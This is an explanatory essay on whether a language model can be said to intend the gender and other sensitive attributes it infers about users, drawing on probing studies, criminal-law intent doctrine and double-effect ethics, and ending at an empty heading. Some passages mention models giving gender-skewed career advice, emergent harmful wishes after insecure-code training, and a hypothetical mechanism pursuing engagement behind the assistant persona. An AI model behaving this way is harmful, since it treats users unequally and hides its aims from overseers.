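# Can a Trained Model Be Said to Intend the Sensitive Attributes It Infers About Users?

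## What the question means

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. During a conversation, such a model's internal state comes to track facts about the user, such as gender, age, race and social class, whether or not the user has mentioned them. Many of these are sensitive attributes, which are traits that the law or moral norms restrict people from using in decisions. Courts and moral philosophers have long distinguished what a person intends from what the person merely foresees, and they often blame people differently for the two. It is not obvious whether a model's guess about its user counts as intended or merely foreseen, or whether the distinction applies to models at all.

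For example, a user who never states a gender might mention dance classes and, some messages later, ask whether to train as a doctor or a nurse. By then the model's internal state has moved closer to its state when users write that they are women, and the model recommends nursing to such users more often than to users who mention boxing.

The case is a composite, though researchers have observed its parts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, put a user's sport into the hidden instructions that precede a chat, as a stored "memory". They then asked the model to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one, using 200 such pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the male-typed job 82.7% of the time when the researchers had classed the sport as male and 62.5% of the time when they had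 classed it as female, so it favoured that job in both cases. It refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". The readings of internal state come from four other models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. It is only a reasonable guess that GPT-5 has a similar state, and newer models may not give the same advice.

### How a guess about the user gets into a model

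A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to the token that actually came next.

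To make a prediction, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the list has 2,880 entries. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed once training ends, activations are computed anew for each text. A list of 2,880 numbers can be pictured as a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. Researchers use a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to find a boundary in that space, and activations "lean towards female" when the point is on the same side of the boundary as it is when users call themselves women. The user model is the part of the internal state that tracks the user's traits.

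Nothing in next-word prediction mentions gender, so it may seem odd that gender turns up. The reason is that facts about a writer help to predict what the writer will put next. If $g$ stands for the writer's gender, then

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{g} p(\text{next} \mid g, \text{text})\, p(g \mid \text{text}).$$

Suppose nine in ten writers who mention their dance classes are women (an invented figure), and a model must predict whether "mum" or "dad" follows "I'm a single". A predictor that ignores the dance classes gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its average surprise is one bit per sentence. A predictor that uses them gives "mum" 0.9 and "dad" 0.1, which lowers the average to about 0.47 bits. The mention of dance classes also helps predict thousands of other continuations. A direct link from "dance" to "mum" would work equally well for this one sentence, but a single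 internal quantity that represents gender works for all of them.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on 10,000 articles from a toy encyclopedia with three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both. Each article had one author and no label showing which kind. A linear classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one kind of author, it produced that author's propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned a variable for authorship without being given one, and its output depended on that variable.

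Real text behaves in a similar way. Inferring a speaker's traits, values and style makes their text easier to predict because these persist across everything they write, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays alone. The particular associations seem to come from the training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied OLMo, whose training data are public, and measured the share of women among the people described in the data as practising each sport. They compared this share with the gender that the model's activations indicate for a user who practises that sport, and found a correlation of 0.78. They acknowledge that this does not establish causation.

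Pre-training produces a model that will continue any document. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as a mixture of further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from scores that reflect human preferences, and sometimes training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. The model still continues a text, but the text is now a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next turn. What a helpful person would say in that turn depends a good deal on who is asking.

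The guess can also be wrong. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) give an example in which Gemma 2, a small Google model, infers that a man who talks about clothing design is a woman. In all three models they tested, stereotyped topics could produce an assumption about gender that contradicted what the user had said at the start.

### Intending and foreseeing

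In 1984 the philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, described a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes that doing so will wear down his sneakers. He does not, in the normal case, intend to wear them down. Bratman's evidence is what the runner is disposed to think about. The runner also intends to get to the track by nine, as a means to running the race, and this sets him to working out how to get there. He spends no thought on how to get the sneakers worn, and does not steer his running by their condition. Ends and means are both things he intends, and direct intention is the usual term for that. The wear is something he foresees. (Criminal lawyers speak of oblique intention where someone acts while sure that a result will follow but without aiming at it.)

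"Intentionally" applies more broadly than "intend". If the sneakers are an heirloom, and the runner notices as he runs that he is ruining them, Bratman thinks he wears them down intentionally but still does not intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts a case from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man paid to pump water into a house carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intended nor wanted to. In Bratman's explanation, we use "intentionally" partly to mark what people are responsible for, while "intend" refers to a state with a particular role in planning. Someone could therefore accept that "the model intentionally gave gendered advice" without accepting that "the model intended to give gendered advice".

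### Four things "intending an attribute" could mean

Taken literally, nobody intends another person's gender. On one influential view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intending is always intending to do something, and "I intend that p" is short for "I intend to bring it about that p". Some philosophers reverse the order and treat intending that something be so as basic. The dispute makes no difference here, because the dancer's gender is neither something the model does nor something it could bring about. The phrase leaves out a verb, and there are at least four ways to complete it:

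- An agent intends to draw the inference: it sets out to learn whether the user is a woman.
- An agent intends to use the attribute: it takes the user's gender as a means to something else, such as advice the user will like.
- An agent intends to treat people differently because of the attribute: women are to get different advice from men.
- An agent has a state that is about the attribute, whatever it intends.

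A human career adviser could satisfy any of these without the others. One adviser may hear about the dance classes and think the client is a woman, without having tried to find out, and do nothing with the thought. Another may ask about hobbies in order to learn the client's gender, perhaps for a statistical return. A third may use gender as a clue to what the client would enjoy, knowing that her female clients will hear about nursing more often as a result, and regret it. A fourth may want women kept out of medicine. Most people would judge the fourth much more harshly than the others, although all four might give a client the same advice.

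The aboutness reading is easy to misunderstand because philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of mental states "to be about, to represent, or to stand for" things, and warns against confusing it with intention in the ordinary sense. Beliefs, fears, hopes and intentions all have intentionality, but intentions also play a distinctive part in producing action, which a belief about someone's gender need not do.

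Taken alone, activations that lean towards "female" are evidence only on this reading. Even then, they may track the femininity of dance as a topic rather than anything about this user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried to prevent a related confusion by training their classifiers on sentences in which the user differs from another person ("I'm poor, my neighbor is rich"). The shift in career advice is evidence that something connected with the dancing affects the output, but it doesn't establish whether the effect operates through gender or whether treating women differently was a goal at all.

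### Whose intention

The intention could belong to the network, the assistant character it presents, the developer that trained it, or the deployer that makes it available to users.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character. *The persona selection model*, a shorter account by Anthropic, where all three work, compares this to discussing what Hamlet wants. Andreas had reached a similar view of the toy encyclopedia, arguing that the network as a whole holds no coherent beliefs but can imitate authors who do.

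How much agency the network has beyond the Assistant's is an open question, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible answers. At one end, the network is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between is a "router", a crude mechanism that picks whichever character best serves some goal from training, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it prefers and one it disprefers. It completed the toss in favour of the preferred task, by 88% to 1% in their main example, whereas the network before post-training was close to even on such tosses. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in the user's turn, though the researchers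 do not think this settles much.

The distinction matters in the dancer's case because the character and the network can differ. GPT-5's Assistant character declines to advise anyone "as a woman". If the character has intentions, that seems to be some evidence that it intends not to give gendered advice, yet the network produces such advice under the character's name. Marks and colleagues compare mistakes like this to a fictional character getting the boiling point of water wrong. The author may have wanted the character to err, or may not have known better. Gendered advice from a character meant to be even-handed could be a mistake of the second kind. The analogy is limited, though, because Hamlet's intentions don't affect anyone outside the play, while the dancer may actually apply to nursing school.

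Developers and deployers are companies made up of people, and nobody doubts that people can intend things. A developer chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward. A deployer, which may be the same company, writes the hidden instructions and decides whether the product remembers a user's hobbies. A deployer that instructs the model to tailor career advice to the user's likely gender intends to use that attribute, whether or not the model does. In the dancer's case, nobody has given such an instruction.

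### Training selects, and nobody need have aimed

A model can have a feature that nobody wanted it to have, because training keeps whatever changes to the parameters improve the score, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Andreas recounts an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next character in the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, well enough to predict ratings with 92% accuracy on film reviews. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

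Post-training is more deliberate, since developers have a character in mind, but it also has results they did not plan. For example, models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a wish to harm people. Anthropic concedes that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know what it is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the worry that an assistant built from fragments of many speakers inherits those speakers' values.

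The link from dancing to "female" probably survived training because it helped prediction, and no one had to intend it. The shift in advice is harder to explain. It may have helped the model predict how people advise one another, human raters may have liked the tailored answers, or it may be a by-product that training neither rewarded nor removed. GPT-5's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which.

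A model may have an aim even if its developer had none. Evolution had no aims, yet it produced animals that do, and Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained by trial and error, with no human games to copy, have learned to pursue victory at chess and Go. Whether a language model's handling of gender is similarly goal-directed depends on how the model works, and its training history cannot settle the question.

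A developer's knowledge can also change while its aims stay the same. Before anyone had measured how a remembered sport affects career advice, a developer could have been unaware of the effect. A developer that has since found the same effect in its own model and releases the model anyway foresees the result, much as the runner foresees the state of his sneakers.

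## Intention, knowledge and recklessness in criminal law

A developer that knows its model gives gendered advice, and releases the model anyway, may still not want anyone to receive that advice. Criminal courts have long dealt with defendants in roughly that position, mostly in murder trials, where the verdict can depend on whether someone who foresaw a death also intended it. Recommending nursing to a woman is not a crime, but criminal law is useful here because lawyers have had to define intention in writing and apply the definition to people who deny having had any.

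### Four levels of fault

In the United States, the standard definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. It has no legal force of its own, but many states have copied from it. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), its provisions on fault have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. Under section 2.02, a person is guilty only if they acted "purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the law may require" towards each material element of the offence.

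An element is, roughly, something the prosecution has to prove. There are three kinds: the person's conduct, the results of that conduct, and the attendant circumstances, which are facts that must hold when the person acts. In a law against buying stolen goods, buying is the conduct, and the fact that the goods are stolen is a circumstance. For purpose and knowledge, the test varies with the kind of element:

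| | Conduct | Circumstance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposely | It is the person's "conscious object" to act in that way | The person is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists | It is the person's "conscious object" to cause it |
| Knowingly | The person is aware of acting in that way | The person is aware that it exists | The person is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow |

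Recklessness and negligence each have the same test for every element of an offence. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the element exists or will result, and negligent if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. In both cases, the lapse must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same situation. A driver who sees a child near the road and speeds past anyway may be reckless, while one who never looks may be negligent. If a statute does not specify a mental state, recklessness is enough, so many offences do not require proof of intention.

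### A user's gender is a circumstance

Suppose it were an offence to cause a woman to give up a career in medicine by giving her one-sided advice. Giving the advice would be the conduct, and her giving up medicine would be the result. Her being a woman would be an attendant circumstance, because it is true before the adviser speaks and the advice does not change it.

An adviser who commits this offence purposely must consciously aim to give her one-sided advice and change her plan, but need only be aware that she is a woman. Similarly, someone who buys a bicycle he knows is stolen would probably prefer that it weren't, so a law that required him to want it stolen would catch almost nobody. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* adopts the same test, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". A person can therefore act "intentionally" with respect to someone's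 gender simply by being aware of it, and in that narrow, technical sense can intend a sensitive attribute.

Because hoping is enough for purpose, an adviser who hopes that a client is a woman, without knowing whether she is, acts purposely but not knowingly towards her gender. An adviser can also act purposely towards a gender the client does not have, for example by wrongly believing that the client is a woman. Gemma 2's inference that a man interested in clothing design was a woman would be an error of this kind, if that inference was a belief at all. The imagined offence would then fail because the client was not a woman. The adviser might still be convicted of attempt, since the Code judges attempts by the circumstances as the person believed them to be.

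Of the four possible meanings of "intending an attribute", the rule on circumstances is closest to having a state about the attribute, because awareness and belief are both such states. The rule requires slightly more, since a person can have a doubt about someone's gender without having a belief about it. Drawing the inference is conduct, so intending to draw it requires a conscious object, such as finding out whether the client is a woman, and an adviser who merely notices the client's gender has no such object. Using gender is also conduct. An adviser who relies on it to give advice the client will like intends that reliance, on the usual view that people intend their chosen means as well as their ends.

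Treating women differently because they are women is harder to fit in. An adviser may know that a client is a woman and recommend nursing only because her chemistry marks are poor. The adviser acts purposely towards her gender, in the Code's sense, but her gender is not the reason for the advice. A law against acting "because of" gender is a law about reasons, and awareness does not satisfy it. (The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for discrimination by governments in *Feeney*, in 1979.)

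Whether a model intended a user's gender could also depend on how its conduct is described, even if nothing about the model changes. The Code does not define "attendant circumstances", so one could describe the adviser's conduct as "giving a client the advice one keeps for women". Gender would then be part of the conduct, and awareness of it would no longer be enough for purpose.

### Direct and oblique intention in English law

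The Law Commission advises the government on law reform in England and Wales. Its consultation paper *Homicide Offences* (2026) ranks three fault elements: intention, recklessness and negligence. There is no separate level for knowledge, so English judges have had to decide whether to class a killer who knew that death would follow, but did not want it, as intentional or reckless.

The terms "direct" and "oblique" intention come from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For Bentham, a consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was among the things that moved the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but was not moved by that prospect. In *Oblique Intention* (1987), Glanville Williams, a leading English scholar of criminal law, set a much stricter test. He required the person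 to accept that the side effect was certain, or practically certain, to accompany what they were aiming at.

In the standard example, a man insures some cargo and puts it on an aircraft with a time bomb so that he can collect the money. He would be glad if the passengers all survived, but he knows that they won't. Their deaths are neither his end nor his means, because the insurer would pay even if the aircraft were empty. Under the Model Penal Code he kills knowingly and not purposely, but the Code's definition of murder covers both. Almost everyone thinks he is a murderer, but in English law he is one only if he intended death or serious injury.

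The House of Lords, then the highest court, took a long time to find a test that gave this answer without also treating every risk-taker as a murderer. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman set fire to a rival's house after making sure that the man they were both attached to was not inside. Two children died. Mrs Hyam said she had only meant to frighten their mother. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords upheld her conviction by three to two, but the three judges in the majority gave different reasons.

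In *R v Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords required more than foresight of a probable consequence to establish intention. A very drunk soldier on leave had beaten his stepfather in a race to load a shotgun, then shot him dead when the stepfather dared him to pull the trigger. He said it had never occurred to him that anyone might get hurt. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter. Lord Bridge held that foresight of consequences belongs "not to the substantive law, but to the law of evidence", so a jury may treat foresight as evidence of intention, but not as intention itself. The foreseen probability also had to be "little short of overwhelming". However, the questions he suggested for juries mentioned only a "natural consequence", and the Lords disapproved them a year later in the case of two miners on strike who had killed a taxi driver by pushing a concrete block off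 a bridge.

The Court of Appeal in *R v Nedrick* (1986) turned these speeches into a form of words for trial judges. Nedrick had poured paraffin through a woman's letter box and set it alight, and her twelve-year-old son died. Most juries, Lord Lane thought, need no definition of intention. Where one does, the judge should tell the jurors that they "are not entitled to infer the necessary intention" unless they feel sure of two things:

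- The defendant's actions made death or serious bodily harm "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)".
- The defendant appreciated that this was the case.

Twelve years later, the House of Lords approved this test in *R v Woollin* (1998), but replaced "infer" with "find". Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface. The prosecution did not allege that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. At one point the trial judge had told the jury that it was enough if Woollin appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they reduced the conviction to manslaughter.

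Virtual certainty is an awkward test for plans that may fail. If the insurance bomb has a bad timer and goes off only one time in three, the passengers' deaths are far from certain, though they are certain if the plan works. A draft criminal law bill of 1993 would have based the test on what the defendant knew would happen if he succeeded in his purpose, but Parliament never enacted it. This matters for language models because their word choice usually involves some randomness, so few of their effects are virtually certain in any one conversation.

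### Whether foresight is intention or evidence of it

Lord Steyn remarked in *Woollin* that, under the approved direction, "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". If that is right, a jury must find intention once it is sure that the result was virtually certain and that the defendant appreciated this. But where the defendant had no direct intention, the direction itself only bars the jury from finding intention unless both conditions are met. It does not require the jury to find intention when they are.

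In *Matthews* (2003), the defendants had thrown a young man off a bridge into a river. The trial judge told the jury that it must find intention if death was virtually certain and the defendants knew it. The Court of Appeal held that this was a misdirection, because juries may find intention in such a case but do not have to (Law Commission, *Homicide law*, 2025).

Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, both professors of criminal law, object that nobody has explained when a jury ought to decline to find intention. The Law Commission had defended this discretion in 2006 as necessary to avoid a more complicated set of rules. Tadros would prefer to define intention narrowly and list other states of mind that are enough for murder. His approach is close to that of the Model Penal Code, which treats knowledge as a separate level of fault, and it avoids stretching the ordinary meaning of "intention".

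The disagreement rarely changes the verdict for human defendants. Someone who pushes a man off a high cliff, knowing the fall will kill him, will struggle to persuade a jury that he didn't intend to kill. But if foresight is only evidence of intention, it is strong evidence because people don't usually do something they know will be fatal unless they want the death or have accepted it as part of the plan. We have no comparable knowledge about language models. A model might predict the effect of its advice perfectly and have no attitude to that effect. On Lord Steyn's view, the prediction would be enough for intention if it amounted to appreciating the result.

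It is not clear how far any of this extends beyond murder. Lord Steyn warned that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law. The law of murder is also likely to change. The Law Commission now proposes to divide murder into two degrees, depending on whether the killer intended death or only serious injury, and expects to publish its final report in 2028 (*Law of homicide*, 2026).

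### Choosing not to know

Courts often treat wilful blindness, a deliberate failure to look, as equivalent to knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), for example, a man had driven a car across the Mexican border for a stranger. He knew that the car had a secret compartment but said he did not know that there was marijuana inside.

Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person counts as knowing that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does, unless he actually believes that it does not. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court also required that the person have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. The Code's rule concerns existing facts, so awareness of a high probability can be enough for a circumstance such as gender, but a person acts knowingly towards a result only if he is aware that his conduct is practically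 certain to cause it.

### Applying the levels to the model

The Model Penal Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, so section 2.02 applies to a language model only by analogy. Hal Ashton has proposed definitions of intent for algorithms, but the ordinary definitions are still worth testing on a language model.

In the dancer's case, the model acts purposely with respect to her gender if it believes that she is a woman. It acts knowingly if she is a woman and it is aware of a high probability that she is. A linear probe might give a probability of 0.9, but that number comes from a classifier the researchers trained and may not be the model's own estimate. The internal state the probe reads would look more like a belief if the model used it for various purposes, such as guessing her clothing size or choosing a pronoun.

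Purpose towards the result is more demanding. Her giving up medicine is the model's conscious object only if the model is in some sense trying to bring it about. The word "conscious" may be a further obstacle, though lawyers use it mainly to exclude inadvertence. Bratman's example of the runner suggests testing for persistence. If she insists on medicine, does the model find another way to interest her in nursing, or does it help her apply to medical school? Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 for a single choice between two jobs, which can't reveal this kind of persistence.

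The model is unlikely to meet the test for knowledge of the result. The remembered sport changed GPT-5's rate of choosing the male-typed job by about 20 percentage points. Even with a difference that large, nobody could be practically certain that the sport would change a given answer, let alone that the user would act on the advice.

To be reckless, the model would have to be aware of a risk that its advice is skewed and give the advice anyway. Tracking the user's gender doesn't amount to tracking its own bias. GPT-5's refusals to give career advice "as a woman" may indicate that it represents such advice as objectionable, but they don't show that it connects the objection with dance classes. Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk, but it does require a standard for what a reasonable agent would have noticed, and no one has settled that standard for language models.

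### Applying the levels to the developer

The developer is an easier case because its employees leave behind emails and test results. Under the Code, a corporation can be guilty of a crime if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence.

If nobody at the company has thought about remembered hobbies, the company is negligent at most, and only if someone should have. If its staff suspect a problem and release the model without checking, they may be reckless. If they are nearly sure of the problem and cancel the test to avoid creating a record, they are wilfully blind. A company that rewards gendered answers because they keep customers happy acts with purpose, since it has adopted different treatment as a means to that end.

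A developer that has measured the effect and regrets it is harder to classify. Suppose that 1,000 users mention a female-classed sport and that GPT-5's rates apply to each of them independently. The model would recommend the male-typed job to about 625 of them, give or take 15, compared with about 827 of 1,000 users who mention a male-classed sport. The developer can be practically certain that some users' advice will change, even though it cannot identify any of those users.

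Whether this counts as knowledge depends on whether the result has to be an effect on a particular person. In *Woollin*, Lord Hope mentioned the terrorist who hides a bomb in an aircraft without knowing who will be on board, and whose intention extends to the whole class of potential victims. But a firm that digs enough tunnels can be almost sure that one of its workers will die, and hardly anyone would call that murder. The firm and the bomber both foresee death, so the difference presumably lies in the firm's precautions and its reasons for digging. By the same reasoning, much would depend on why the developer released the model and what it did to reduce the effect.

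The developer's position may also depend on whether the model is a tool or an agent with intentions of its own. If it is a tool, its output is the developer's own doing, and foreseeing a result as virtually certain might be enough for the developer to intend it. If it is an agent, the developer looks more like an accomplice. The Law Commission explains that, since 2016, English law has required accomplices to intend the other person's crime, not merely foresee it. Attributing intentions to the model may therefore make it harder to attribute them to the developer.

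### What experiments would have to establish

Several of these elements have nothing to do with the inside of a model. Whether the user is a woman is a fact about her. What the developer knew is a matter for its records, and whether a risk was unjustifiable is a value judgement. Other elements depend on facts about the model that only experiments could supply:

- whether its internal state represents this user as a woman, or only dance as a feminine topic (fault towards the circumstance);
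- whether the advice depends on that state (using the attribute);
- whether the model represents the likely effect on her, or its own tendency to give gendered advice (knowledge and recklessness);
- whether it would change its approach to keep her heading towards nursing (purpose towards the result).

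## Means and side effects in double-effect ethics

In a murder trial, the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it affects how guilty the killer is. Some moral philosophers think it also affects whether the act was wrong at all. The doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. A developer that regrets its model's gendered advice might hope to rely on this doctrine. Whether it can depends partly on what counts as a means, which philosophers have found hard to define.

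### The doctrine and the two bombers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas thought he may, because one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". Someone who kills an attacker in self-defence intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good.

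Joseph Mangan, a Catholic theologian, gave the doctrine a standard modern form in 1949. A person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

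Some philosophers add that the person acting must look for less harmful alternatives, and Michael Walzer argued that this can require accepting extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. The doctrine therefore doesn't excuse every unintended harm. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't defend himself by saying he only meant to stop the pain. Catholic tradition absolutely prohibits killing an innocent person as a means, while secular versions may say only that it needs a stronger justification than killing as a side effect.

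The usual illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. In Bratman's version, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints, Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy population into giving up. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill everyone in it. He has worried about these deaths a good deal but has decided that destroying the plant outweighs them. Both pilots expect the same deaths and the same contribution to victory. The doctrine holds that Strategic Bomber's mission might be permissible but Terror Bomber's is not.

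### What makes something a means

Both pilots expect the children to die, so Bratman distinguishes them by how they plan, not by what they predict. He gives three marks of an intended means.

Intended means differ from foreseen side effects in three ways. First, an agent has to work out how to achieve an intended means. Terror Bomber has to find a way to kill the children, for instance by learning when they will be in class, but Strategic Bomber doesn't. Second, the agent has to rule out plans that conflict with the means. Suppose each pilot could order a useful troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The evacuation counts against the order only for Terror Bomber, because his plan depends on the children being there. Third, the agent tracks success and adjusts. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber will go after them, whereas Strategic Bomber will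 still head for the plant.

According to a simpler test in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on the criminal law, an action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur. If the school turns out to be empty, Terror Bomber has failed but Strategic Bomber has not.

These tests also apply to career advice. An adviser who wants to keep women out of medicine will look for arguments that put them off, avoid mentioning a scholarship for female medical students, and try something else when a client isn't persuaded. An adviser who merely foresees that her female clients will hear more about nursing does none of this.

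### Whether the inferred attribute is a means

An agent can adopt reliance on a user's gender as a means. The doctrine of double effect does not apply directly to the gender itself, because gender is not a harm.

Suppose a user mentions her dance classes and asks how many kilometres there are in three miles. The network may well estimate her gender, because it runs the same layers over any text, but the answer is about 4.8 regardless, so the estimate is a by-product of reading. If she then asks which size of running shoe to order, the estimate may matter, because some countries size men's and women's shoes differently. A linear probe can detect the estimate but can't show whether it contributes to a reply. That requires evidence that the output changes when the estimate does, which researchers have looked for by altering the network's internal state directly.

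Even this would establish only that the estimate is a means in a causal sense. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, points out that the doctrine's third condition could refer either to what in fact helps produce the good effect or to what the agent believes is a means to it. If Strategic Bomber destroys the plant but the enemy surrenders only because the children have died, their deaths ended the war without being part of his plan. Roughley thinks it would be absurd to condemn the bombing for that reason, so the condition must concern what the agent believes is a means. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which offers a formal test of intention, likewise makes intention depend on the agent's beliefs about cause and effect.

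Much human behaviour has the same gap. An adviser may speak more slowly to older clients without realising it. Their age affects how she speaks, and the slower pace may help them follow her, but she hasn't adopted their age as a means to anything. If she noticed the habit and kept it because it helped, she would be using their age as a means. A model's estimate of gender could affect its advice in either way. Bratman's marks may help distinguish the two cases, since an agent that relies on gender as a means has a reason to get it right. It might ask about gender when the cues conflict, and it should change its advice when it learns that it guessed wrong.

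Relying on gender can also be a means even when giving unequal advice is not. The adviser who uses gender as a clue to what her clients will enjoy is an example. If women came to like the idea of medicine as much as men do, she would recommend it to both equally, and her plan would still succeed. Equal recommendations would defeat the plan of the adviser who wants women kept out of medicine.

The developer that regrets the effect probably satisfies Mangan's second and third conditions, because it neither wants the unequal advice nor gains anything through it. It may still fail the fourth condition or the requirement to minimise harm. If it could remove most of the effect with a month's work and chooses not to, the doctrine does little to justify its conduct. A company that adopts gendered answers as a means of keeping customers happy could still argue that its profits depend on customers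 enjoying the advice, not on any woman giving up medicine, so the harm is only a side effect.

### The closeness problem

Replies of this kind raise a long-standing worry in philosophy called the closeness problem. It is the difficulty of saying when two descriptions are so tightly linked that anyone who intends one must intend the other. Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of a cave. The water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't want to kill him but "only to blow him into small pieces". Yet his death does nothing to clear the exit, and they would escape even if he somehow survived the explosion.

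Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over, and that his plan would still work if they came back to life afterwards. On this view, he does not strictly intend their deaths. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that such a narrow view of intended means would make the traditional doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

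Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, answers Bennett by arguing that Terror Bomber's killing is a means. Something has to produce the appearance of death, and Terror Bomber has chosen to produce it by killing, when he could in theory have used holograms. This answer doesn't work for a harder case from Mark Johnston, in which the enemy's leaders sit in a fortress and will surrender if their screens register nuclear explosions over civilian targets. Only the explosions affect the screens, so the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. Delaney suggests that a rational person can't intend to set off a nuclear weapon over a town without also intending to kill the people in it, because the two are too close to separate. Delaney concedes that nobody has replaced this felt closeness with a precise standard.

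The analogous defence for a model is that it responded to the dance classes and not to the user's gender. This defence fails, without any appeal to closeness, if the network first converts "dance classes" into an estimate of gender and bases its advice on that estimate. If the network instead links dancing directly to nursing, without using gender, it will also suggest nursing to men who dance, but not to a woman who boxes.

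Dancing and being a woman come apart far more easily than being blown to pieces and dying. However, people usually give more than one cue. Suppose again that nine in ten users who mention dance classes are women, and that equal numbers of men and women use the chatbot. If a user gives two more cues that are equally telling, and the three are independent among users of the same gender, the odds that the user is a woman become

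$$9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 99.9%. Among users who give all three cues, a model that responds only to the cues would treat almost the same people differently as one that responds to gender.

But a near-certain connection can't be enough for closeness. Bombing the munitions plant is just as certain to destroy the school, and the doctrine is supposed to distinguish Strategic Bomber from Terror Bomber. It may be more useful to ask why the cue works. Suppose women who dance are no keener on nursing than other women, and men who dance are no keener than other men. Dancing then helps predict an interest in nursing only because it indicates gender, and it would not help anyone who already knew the client's gender. A human adviser who understood this and still said "I only went by the dance classes" would sound much like Foot's cavers. She would have a better defence if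 dancers were keener on nursing than non-dancers of the same sex.

A model with no representation of gender differs from that adviser. Gender may explain why the link exists, through the habits of the people who wrote the training text, but it isn't part of anything the model could be said to plan. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the model discriminates in effect than that it intends to use gender. Delaney warns against "backsolving", which means deciding first whether an act is permissible and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to match. Rejecting the conclusion about the model simply because its advice is objectionable would be an example of this.

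### Quinn's revision

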